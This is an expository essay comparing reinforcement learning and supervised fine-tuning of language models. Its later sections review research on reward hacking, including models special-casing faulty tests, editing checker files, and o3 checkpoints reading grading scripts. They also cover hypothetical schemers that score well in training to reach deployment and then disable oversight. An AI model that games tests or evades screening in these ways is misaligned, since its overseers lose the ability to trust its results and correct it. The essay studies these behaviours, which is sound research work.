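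People could label new behaviour as it appears, but this would take a lot of time. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a 7-billion-parameter model in which the reward function scored about 138,000 responses. At a minute per response, a person would need about 2,300 hours to score them.

Exploration can add successful actions that a fixed dataset lacks, but only if the current policy has a reasonable chance of sampling them. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per prompt, fewer than one prompt in a thousand produces a success. With a reward of 0 or 1, the other prompts give no gradient. In the puzzle experiments in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), the base models struggled to earn any reward, so reinforcement learning had to start from models with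 ten steps of supervised training.

### Online and offline preference training

Developers can train directly on people's comparisons, as DPO does (the offline route), or fit a reward model to the comparisons and use it to score fresh samples (the online route). Online training usually works better, which is puzzling because the reward model learned from the same comparisons.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two routes share their optima under ideal conditions. Any policy π can act as a scoring rule that gives response y a score of log π(y|x). The Bradley–Terry model turns differences between scores into predicted preferences, and offline training finds the policy π̂ whose scores best fit the comparisons. Online training starts by fitting a reward model. If the available reward models are exactly the scoring rules that policies can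 express, this is the same fitting problem, and its solution is

r(x, y) = log π̂(y|x)

The reinforcement learning stage then maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The best policy for that objective has probabilities proportional to exp(r). Here r = log π̂, so the best policy is π̂, and online training reaches the same policy by a longer route.

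For example, if A and B are the only possible responses and 75 of 100 people prefer A, offline training gives A and B probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The matching reward model gives them scores of log 0.75 and log 0.25, and exponentiating these scores gives the same probabilities.

The result holds for any number of comparisons, whichever responses they cover, but it requires exact optimisation and reward models that can express the same scoring rules as the policies. A version with a reference model, which corresponds to DPO, also requires that the model can represent the best unrestricted policies.

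Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for SFT. SPIN, an online method, treats each demonstration as the preferred response and a fresh sample from the model as the rejected one. Its linear version gives every fresh sample the same weight, so by the baseline argument these samples contribute nothing on average, and the expected update is the same as in SFT. Sampling from the current policy therefore helps only if something distinguishes good samples from bad ones.

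### Testing explanations for the gap

To find out why practice differs from the theorem, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. Both routes started from the same SFT model and used the same human comparisons and the DPO loss. For the online route, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, scored them with a reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports the percentage of the time that GPT-4o preferred each model's summary to a human-written one.

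| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the SFT model took the same number of gradient steps as offline DPO, so extra training does not explain the gap. Swamy and colleagues consider five other explanations and find none of them sufficient:

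- *Fresh samples contain more information.* Their labels come from a reward model that learned from the old comparisons, so they add no new human judgements.
- *Online training stays closer to the reference model.* Both routes used the same form of regularisation, and in earlier work an explicit KL penalty did not fully close DPO's gap.
- *Redundant samples make optimisation easier*, as extra filled-in squares make a sudoku easier. Nearly tripling the data for online DPO barely changed the win rate.
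- *Reward models make better use of varied data.* Online training still improved the offline DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single model's samples.
- *Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.* They did, but they also predicted held-out comparisons of the familiar kind better, and that difference needs an explanation too.

Swamy and colleagues argue that the results differ because checking is often easier than generating. In a maze, a reward model only has to learn that a route should reach the exit without passing through a wall, whereas a policy has to learn the right direction in every square. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but too small to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for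 some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

Summarization seems to fit this account. When the researchers used reward models to choose the best of up to 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as one with 6.9 billion.

The explanation also implies that the gap should disappear when checking a summary is as hard as generating one. The later version of the paper tests this in two ways. The first test used two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Offline DPO had a win rate of 21.9% and online DPO 23.2%. The second used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a hidden reference summary. Checking a summary then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352.

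Both results match the prediction, but other factors could also explain them. There are fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them and fresh samples add less. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the references, and if its scores were inaccurate, online training would not help however hard the summaries were to write.

Under the theorem, the two routes share a set of optima, but training need not reach the same member of that set, and fresh samples may affect which one it reaches. In the earlier example where people compared only A and B, DPO could give the third response, C, a probability of 20% or 96% without changing its loss. Online training would sample C more often as its probability rose, and the reward model would score it. That score would be extrapolated from other responses, so it would add no human judgement,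 but it would push C's probability up or down. If checking is easier to learn than generating, the reward model's extrapolation should also be better than the policy's own.

### Does the loss or the data cause forgetting?

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues measured it by training models on one of three tasks: following detailed instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or combining numbers to reach a target (Countdown). For SFT, they trained the models on correct answers generated by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average drop on the others, in percentage points, with a negative drop meaning an improvement.

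| Model and trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

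Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own samples, penalises drift from the initial policy and weights responses by their advantage. Removing the drift penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, which used no advantage estimate, also forgot little. They sometimes learned less than those trained with GRPO, and a model that changes less tends to forget less. But on MMLU, REINFORCE gave Llama most of SFT's gain without any average drop on the other tasks, so slower learning cannot explain the whole difference.

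The remaining possible explanation is the source of the data. Chen and colleagues tested it by keeping the SFT loss and varying how recently the model had produced its training answers. SFT on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting. When two Qwen models instead generated new answers at the start of every epoch (a complete pass through the training prompts), they matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the trained task and forgot little or nothing. Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model then fell short of the same accuracy, even with more epochs.

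In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separate the effect of the data source from the effect of negative weights by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards used fresh samples, but only GRPO gave wrong answers negative weights. SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO, used fixed data, but only SimPO trained against wrong answers. The two methods with fresh samples behaved alike and preserved old abilities better than SFT and SimPO, which also behaved alike.

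The comparison between SFT and 0/1 REINFORCE is the closest to a direct test of the equivalence. The two methods differ in which correct answers they train the model on, and that difference caused the forgetting.

### Staying close to the original model

A task often has many correct solutions, and a model's own samples tend to be ones it already uses. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this with a small network that had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer.

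Suppose the original network answers "4" 40% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. If it trains on its own correct answers, it ends up answering "4" 80% of the time and "2" 20% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If it trains instead on the answers of a demonstrator who always says "2", it becomes equally accurate, but its divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30.

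Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a policy's own samples always gives the closest fully successful policy by this measure. Under further conditions, they extend the result to repeated policy gradient training, which they treat as alternating between filtering samples and refitting the model. Ordinary gradient steps only approximate that process. In the earlier example with two correct actions, REINFORCE kept increasing the share of the more common one. Filtering once and refitting preserved their ratio, so the policy stayed closer to where it started.

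In the digit experiment, the trained network's divergence from the original predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language model experiments, R² was 0.71. Both figures use KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the original policy and π is the trained one, while the proof concerns KL(π‖π₀). This difference matters little in the digit task, where KL(π‖π₀) also reached an R² of 0.93.

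Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their models and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, using another model's answers moved it further from its starting point than using its own (a divergence of 48.4 compared with 39.3) but caused less forgetting (28.9 points compared with 34.6). Divergence on the new task therefore helps predict how much a model forgets but doesn't fully determine it.

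If staying close to the original model protects old abilities, SFT on labels chosen for closeness should protect them too. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate labels that were closest to the original network's answers. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's balance between new and old abilities. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) similarly leaves the SFT loss unchanged and makes the off-policy data more on-policy.

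The direction of the KL divergence alone does not predict which method forgets less. Chen and colleagues simulated policies as bell curves, with one target peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. A policy with a single peak had to move away from the old knowledge, and the supervised objective lost slightly less of it than the reinforcement learning objective (0.64 compared with 0.70 on their overlap scale). A policy with two peaks could keep one in place and move the other. The supervised objective then lost 0.12, while the reinforcement learning objective kept the old peak largely intact. When Chen and colleagues moved the new target further away, reinforcement learning also began to forget.

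### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities rather than whether it acquires new ones that generalise. An influential 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues tested generalisation by changing the rules of a task after training. In one of its results, which Lambert summarises in *Lecture 10*, models learned to navigate with absolute directions such as "north" and were then tested on relative directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

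Lin and colleagues argue that much of this failure comes from training with instructions that never change. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and then changed the names of the moves. In a "fake" test, the prompt gave new names but the scoring accepted only the old ones. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's success rates.

| Training | Original task | Moves named by letters | Larger grid and two boxes | Fake test |
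|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied instructions | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first model could still solve the puzzles, as its score on the fake test shows, but it ignored the new names because it hadn't needed to read the names in its training data. Varied instructions fixed that, and worked reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The combination beat reinforcement learning in most conditions on Sokoban and on an arithmetic card game. One exception was the five-card version of the game, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.37 with reinforcement learning and 0.23 with the best SFT.

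Two features of the experiment limit the comparison. The worked reasoning came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so SFT learned from the results of another model's exploration. In Sokoban, the reward was 1 for matching an expert's move and a small score for a correctly formatted answer that didn't match. The reinforcement learner was therefore also learning from expert labels, and it received little reward for finding a different solution. The experiment shows that good data can make SFT generalise, but it is a weak test of what a reward for solving the puzzle could achieve.

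### Matching the amount of data

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem performed about as well in mathematics but worse elsewhere. However, reinforcement learning had used eight answers per problem, so they enlarged the SFT dataset to match.

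SFT almost matched reinforcement learning on general reasoning when it was trained on about 39,000 answers, the number of correct answers in the reinforcement learning run. It fully matched reinforcement learning with about 138,000, the total number of answers in that run. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the answers came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, Qwen3-14B.

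About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong, and SFT gave them the same positive weight as correct ones, which a reward for correctness would never do. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers can still contain useful reasoning steps. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning experiment, however, the model trained without the filter solved only about half as many tasks. That model learned from its own answers, while Hou and colleagues' model imitated stronger models. A model can still learn from a stronger model's wrong answers because earlier training has already improved the policy that produced them.

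Larger datasets also contained more of the rare solution methods. Hou and colleagues used another model to identify 138 methods in the answers and found that models trained on more data used the rare ones more often in other subjects. They also prove, for a simplified one-layer network, that SFT can fail on methods that are rare in its data while reinforcement learning succeeds. However, the proof makes the task easier for reinforcement learning by giving it the exact gradient of the expected reward, so it never has to discover a rare method by sampling.

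Some of the original gap may come from the format of the answers more than from reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where questions typically have ten options, the model scored 9.2 before training, 45.7 after reinforcement learning, and 1.1 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers, with one answer per problem. The SFT score is far below chance, most likely because the scoring software could not find an answer in the expected format. That would still be a failure to generalise, but a few examples of the format might fix it.

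### What relabelling could fix

The table shows which causes of the difference would disappear if a developer drew fresh samples at every training step and gave each action a new weight, and which causes would remain without further changes.

| Cause | Would relabelling remove it? | What a reward or value function adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights go out of date as the policy improves | Yes, if the labeller compares actions with the current policy | Automatic recalculation |
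| Data from elsewhere pull the model away from its old behaviour | Largely; new data every epoch were nearly enough in Chen and colleagues' tests | A cheap way to filter new samples |
| New behaviour has no labels | Yes, if people can label it fast enough | Scores for every new sample |
| Good steps are spread across different runs | Only if the labeller works out each step's long-term value | A value function can combine the runs |
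| Judging is easier to learn than generating | Yes, if people keep judging new samples | A reward model can extend old judgements to new samples |
| Training instructions never vary | No, because new samples answer the same prompts | Nothing; the prompts have to vary |
| The model almost never succeeds | No, because there are no successes to label | Partial credit, if the reward can recognise progress; otherwise the model needs demonstrations or easier tasks |

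## What does the equivalence imply about the goals a model learns?

Two models that behave alike throughout training can still act very differently later if their motives differ. In policy gradient methods, reward is only a number that scales each update, which gives some reason to doubt that a model trained on rewards will end up pursuing reward. But training also favours whatever scores well, and a model that aims for a high score is likely to get one.

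### Reward as the size of an update

The REINFORCE update, R∇log π(a|s), does not require the network to predict or prefer reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) concludes that trained agents generally will not make reward their main goal.

Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to deliver reward. The updates make the robot more likely to pick up rubbish when it sees some. The robot may later learn that the button triggers the updates, but if it has never acted to get the button pressed, training has not had a chance to strengthen that motive. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

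Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't plan with a learned model of the environment. He also corrected the original essay's claim that reward reinforces the computations that led to an action. The revised essay says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. This is closer to the formula, because the gradient changes the parameters in whatever way raises an output's probability fastest, and that change doesn't necessarily strengthen the computation that produced the output.

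Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes a similar case by following the training loop. The model acts, a separate program scores the actions, and gradient descent then changes the parameters. Ringer compares this to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without giving any dog a biscuit. On this view, training selects behaviour rather than offering the model an incentive.

Ringer's further conclusion, that no learned goal will be "get more reward" because the model never sees the reward, is too strong. A coding agent can often read the tests that determine its score, and some networks receive their past rewards as input. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* discusses a network that REINFORCE trains on a task where the rewarded action occasionally changes. The network can learn to estimate from its recent failures how likely it is that the rewarded action has changed,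 and to switch actions after, say, five failures in a row. REINFORCE uses reward only to scale updates, but the procedure the network learns maximises reward.

### Why training might still produce reward-seekers

Suppose the tests are correct for 98% of coding tasks and wrong for the other 2%. A model that tries to write correct programs passes at most 98% of the time, while a model that tries to pass the tests can pass every time. If the model samples both kinds of behaviour during training on the tasks with wrong tests, the policy gradient pushes it towards passing the tests.

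In the comments on Turner's essay, one critic argued that this higher score is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find policies that aim at reward. On this view, ordinary reward signals already differ from the intended task, so training data favour the score over the task even if the model never finds a reward button.

Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. In the example, a model that tries to write correct programs but habitually special-cases suspicious tests also passes every time. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. The critic replies that people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it.

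They also disagreed about exploration. A policy gradient cannot reinforce an action the model never takes, so Turner argued that a model could keep its goals by avoiding actions it foresees would change them. Another commenter found such a model odd, because a system that can predict how training will change it can also predict the reward, and a system that plans would normally pursue that reward.

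The objection is strongest for systems that choose actions by searching for the highest predicted reward, because their developers have programmed them to pursue reward. Q-learning, which passes credit back through estimated values, likewise picks the action with the highest estimated return. It provably finds an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state. Turner accepts this result but doubts that it applies to a capable agent in the real world, which would destroy itself if it tried everything. Even a planner usually relies on learned estimates, so in an unfamiliar situation the action it rates highest may not earn the most reward.

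### What identical updates imply

If two training procedures start from the same parameters and make the same changes at every step, they produce the same network. Any goals it has are therefore the same too. Training software may call the numbers "weights" or "advantages", but if the tokens, the numbers and the rest of the calculation match, the name leaves no trace in the model. (Procedures that match only in expectation can still produce different models, because they draw different samples, but so can two runs of a single procedure.)

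The claim that reinforcement learning creates goals and supervised fine-tuning does not must therefore depend on a difference between the updates. Reinforcement learning usually trains on the model's own samples, gives some of them negative weights and recalculates the weights as the model improves. It also often runs for longer, on tasks that require pursuing an outcome over many steps. These differences may well affect goals, but a developer can introduce most of them into supervised training or remove them from reinforcement learning.

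Supervised training can spread an unwanted tendency beyond the examples it uses. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning on reward hacking in tasks with only minor harm raised the rate of successful reward hacking in tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the experiment doesn't show how far the tendency would spread in ordinary use.

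Identical updates also limit how much a developer's intentions matter. Ringer discusses an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to reach the coin, but when the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the right. On the training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have given the same scores, and so the same updates and the same agent. Because the scores could not distinguish the two goals, which one the agent pursued depended on the network, its starting point and the levels.

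Sharing only an optimum is a weaker condition, so the trained models can also differ. The two rewards for the prime-number task, for example, share an optimum, but one of them initially trains the model to special-case. Two models could finish training with fully honest answers to the training prompts and still respond differently to a new prompt with a faulty test, because their parameters changed differently during training. Rewards that leave every advantage unchanged, such as those that differ by potential-based shaping, avoid this problem as long as the environment stays the same and the algorithm uses exact advantages.

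### Which motives does training select?

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine the two sides of the earlier dispute. They treat a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will survive, they draw a causal diagram. For a coding agent, the diagram shows that actions affect how many tests pass and how a reward model scores the code. These results determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence at deployment.

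Three kinds of motive can do equally well in this diagram:

- *Fitness-seekers* want the influence itself, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that influence would later help them get, such as long-term power, and they score well in order to reach deployment.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the user in another, that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

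Ideal versions of all three take the same actions in training, so the updates to those actions are also the same. After deployment, a schemer may try to disable oversight, while a kludge may behave much as it did in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who find reward-seekers plausible should also take other kinds of fitness-seekers seriously, since their risks differ.

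A flawed reward puts the intended motive at a disadvantage. A model motivated only to follow instructions loses some reward on the 2% of tasks with faulty tests. Training could still produce this motive, because it never optimises behaviour perfectly and many hacks that would raise reward never come up in the samples. Mallen and Shlegeris call the other influences "priors". Pretraining may make helpful motives easy to learn, while a single general goal may take fewer parameters than many special habits. They also argue that the large number of possible long-term goals makes schemers more likely. A commenter objected that such counting means little without evidence about which goals neural networks tend to learn. This seems right, since training doesn't pick goals at random.

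Developers also select models when they decide which ones to deploy. They might credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, and then not deploy it if it accepts. This test would screen out reward-seekers, but a careful schemer would refuse the offer and pass, so the test may favour models with a worse motive.

In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says that the model leaves out the AI's own reflection and deliberation, which may turn out to be the main cause of its motives. The model also works less well when early events have lasting effects. For example, a penalty early in training could stop an agent from ever trying a certain kind of hack again, even if a subtler version would have been rewarded.

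Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, put much more weight on pretraining. They propose that a language model learns from its pretraining text to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, the effect of an update would depend partly on what sort of character would have written the response. This account is compatible with the equivalence because the updates themselves would be the same.

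Evidence about current models is hard to interpret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models act on what they believe a grader will reward. Their *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports results for two training checkpoints related to OpenAI's o3, on tests designed to reveal this behaviour. The checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some o3 checkpoints also searched for the grading script and read it.

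Turner responds to findings of this kind in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may want the reward itself or something else that the reward would help it get. One person who replied to the essay accepts that o3 probably wouldn't seize control of its reward signal if it could, but argues that o3 wants to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with tests. Stronger versions of this motive, the reply continues, could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a desire for reward.

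### The perfect-labels experiment

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found a case where correct rewards didn't prevent a model from learning to hack. They gave GPT-4o-mini short coding problems, each with several visible tests, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to special-case the wrong one.

They generated the training data with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests, "even if you must special-case your solution". With this prompt, 28% of responses were hacks. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected ones that another language model judged honest, and removed any remaining hacks. They also inspected the data by hand and found two or three special-cased solutions the judge had missed. The final dataset contained 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that preceded it.

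Azarbal and colleagues deleted the system prompt before fine-tuning, so the model learned to produce these responses without a prompt encouraging it to hack. In a control condition, they kept the prompt. They then tested the models on new problems from the same source, with and without the system prompt.

| Training data | Prompt during training | Effect on hacking by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions only | Encouragement kept | Fell |
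| Honest solutions only | Encouragement deleted | Rose well above the untrained model's rate |
| Hacks only | Encouragement kept | Rose slightly more than in the row above |
| Hacks only | Encouragement deleted | Rose most |

The solutions were honest, but by an automated count, the model mentioned the tests in 50% of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one text, it considered adding a condition to satisfy the faulty tests before deciding to "initially implement the correct logic first". Many others were ordinary discussions of the problem.

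Azarbal and colleagues also considered *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. This usually depends on the two models sharing a starting point, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. In every case, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to explain at least part of the result, though subliminal learning may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini.

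One commenter suggested that filtering had favoured problems that are hard to hack, where the closest a model can get to hacking is to talk about it. Choosing from ten responses per problem reduces this bias, because problems with many hacks can still supply an honest answer. Another commenter pointed out that the comparison with training on hacks is uneven, because a model trained on hacks with the system prompt in place may mainly learn to follow that prompt, and it has no such instruction to follow once the prompt is removed.

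The most useful missing control is training on the solutions without the reasoning. Several commenters asked for it, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable. If hacking did not rise under that training, the reasoning text would be the main cause of the original increase. The experiment covers only one small coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of it.

Turner took the result as support for the view that reward strengthens the reasons behind an action as well as the action. For a model that reasons in text, part of this follows from the label weights, because the reasoning tokens are also actions and fine-tuning gave each of them a weight of 1, even though the labels were perfect only as judgements of the final program. A commenter noted that strengthening written reasoning is different from strengthening the hidden computation behind an output, which the experiment didn't test.

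### How re-prompting changes the reward

Importance weighting, which earlier turned demonstrations into rewards of 1/π, can also describe the deleted prompt. The following calculation is not part of Azarbal and colleagues' analysis. Let c be the prompt that generates a response y, let c′ be the prompt used in training, and let R(y) be 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a hack. The expected update is

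Σ π(y|c) R(y) ∇log π(y|c′) = Σ π(y|c′) × [R(y) π(y|c)/π(y|c′)] × ∇log π(y|c′)

The right-hand side is an on-policy update at c′ with the reward in square brackets. Changing the prompt therefore multiplies the reward for each response by π(y|c)/π(y|c′). An honest response that is five times more likely under c than under c′ gets five times the reward.

Suppose test-focused reasoning leads to a hack 50% of the time and ordinary reasoning leads to one 5% of the time. Suppose also that the model uses test-focused reasoning in 10% of responses to the neutral prompt and 50% of responses to the encouraging one, and ordinary reasoning in the rest. It would then hack 9.5% of the time with the neutral prompt and 27.5% of the time with the encouraging one, which is close to the 28% in the experiment.

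| Reasoning and solution | Probability, neutral prompt | Probability, encouraging prompt | Outcome label | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-focused, honest | 5% | 25% | 1 | 5 |
| Test-focused, hack | 5% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, honest | 85.5% | 47.5% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, hack | 4.5% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |

No hack receives any reward, but test-focused reasoning now receives 2.5 on average, compared with 0.53 for ordinary reasoning, so training makes it more common. If the labels had been attached to on-policy samples from the neutral prompt, test-focused reasoning would have averaged 0.5 and ordinary reasoning 0.95, and training would have made test-focused reasoning rarer. Training on correct outcome labels can therefore reward whatever the first prompt encouraged, even though the labels don't show it.

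The control result follows from the same numbers. Test-focused reasoning appears in 34% of the filtered responses. Training on these responses moves the model's share towards 34%, down from 50% when the encouraging prompt stays in place and up from 10% when the prompt is deleted.

Whether hacking rises depends on how training changes the link between reasoning and solutions. If training only raised the share of test-focused reasoning to 34%, the hacking rate would rise from 9.5% to about 21%. But the update also teaches the model to follow test-focused reasoning with an honest solution. If each choice has its own adjustable score and the training steps are small, the hacking rate in this example first rises from 9.5% to about 10.7%, then falls towards zero, which is the rate for a model that fits the data perfectly.

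The calculation therefore explains why the reasoning changes and why a short training run could increase hacking, but not why the increase was so large. One commenter guessed that the model's habits of reasoning are easier to change than its tendency to act on that reasoning. If so, the result would be closer to 21%. The same commenter's explanation fits the models that hacked often at the start. Test-focused reasoning was presumably already common in them, so the data could add less of it, and the honest solutions could remove more hacking. Another commenter predicted that hacking would eventually fall with longer training, as it does in the example.

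The formula also ignores how learning on one problem transfers to another, and it treats a whole response as a single action. If the first prompt makes each of 200 tokens 2% more likely, the whole response becomes about 52 times more likely, even if no single word looks suspicious. Some influence of the prompt could therefore survive a filter that removes every mention of tests, but we can't tell from Azarbal and colleagues' data whether it did.

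### Reversing the prompts

The same multiplier can work against hacking. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a 2026 paper by Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, generates responses with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and trains on them with a prompt that permits it. The flawed scoring rule stays the same.

Suppose the reward is the number of tests passed, and one test is wrong, so a hack passes three tests and an honest program passes two. The model hacks 5% of the time with the discouraging prompt and 50% with the permissive one. Changing the prompt multiplies the reward for hacks by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and the reward for honest programs by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The effective rewards are then 0.3 and 3.8, so the update favours honest programs instead of hacks. If honest programs earned no reward, the update would still favour hacks, because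 0.3 is more than 0.

This describes the update for the permissive prompt. The benefit for ordinary prompts depends on the model generalising, presumably by learning to resist misbehaviour even where a prompt allows it. The paper reports that the method reduced four kinds of misbehaviour: satisfying a crude evaluation metric at the expense of quality, special-casing wrong tests, overwriting evaluation functions and flattering users. In the crude-metric experiments, which used GPT-4.1-mini, training on the best-scoring of 50 responses increased gaming whenever the two prompts were the same, whether they encouraged gaming, discouraged it or were neutral. The multiplier is 1 in all three cases, so the flawed reward has its usual effect.

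In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that relied on an imperfect lie detector. When the detector caught 70% of lies, changing the prompts reduced deception compared with standard training. They later found that much of this benefit could have come from a side effect. The change of prompt pushed many responses outside GRPO's clipping range, so those responses dropped out of the update, and random changes of prompt worked about as well. When the detector caught 95% of lies, standard training did better:

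| Training with the 95% detector | Deceptive responses | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| Standard | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Changed prompts | 6.0% | 1.71 |

The method also made some models slightly worse at following instructions. This makes sense because it trains them on responses that don't do what the prompt asks or allows.

### How a few bad demonstrations affect later training

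Supervised data can also determine which behaviours a later reward strengthens. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file that checks the solution. The training reward is 1 if the check passes. A hidden true reward is 1 only if the arithmetic is right, so the researchers can count hacks exactly.

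They first trained eight models with GRPO, without first fine-tuning them on the task. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on all 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced unprompted when it couldn't find an answer.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But during GRPO, several that had previously stayed honest began to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked in 96.3% of cases when it always chose its most likely next token, and in 85.0% with ordinary sampling. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, so the demonstrations didn't have the same effect on every model.

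The reward was the same with and without the demonstrations. The demonstrations mattered because a policy gradient can strengthen only what the model samples, and even a hacking rate of 1.2% produces about three hacks in a batch of 256 responses. The hacking came from both SFT and reinforcement learning, since the demonstrations supplied the behaviour and the reward made it dominant.

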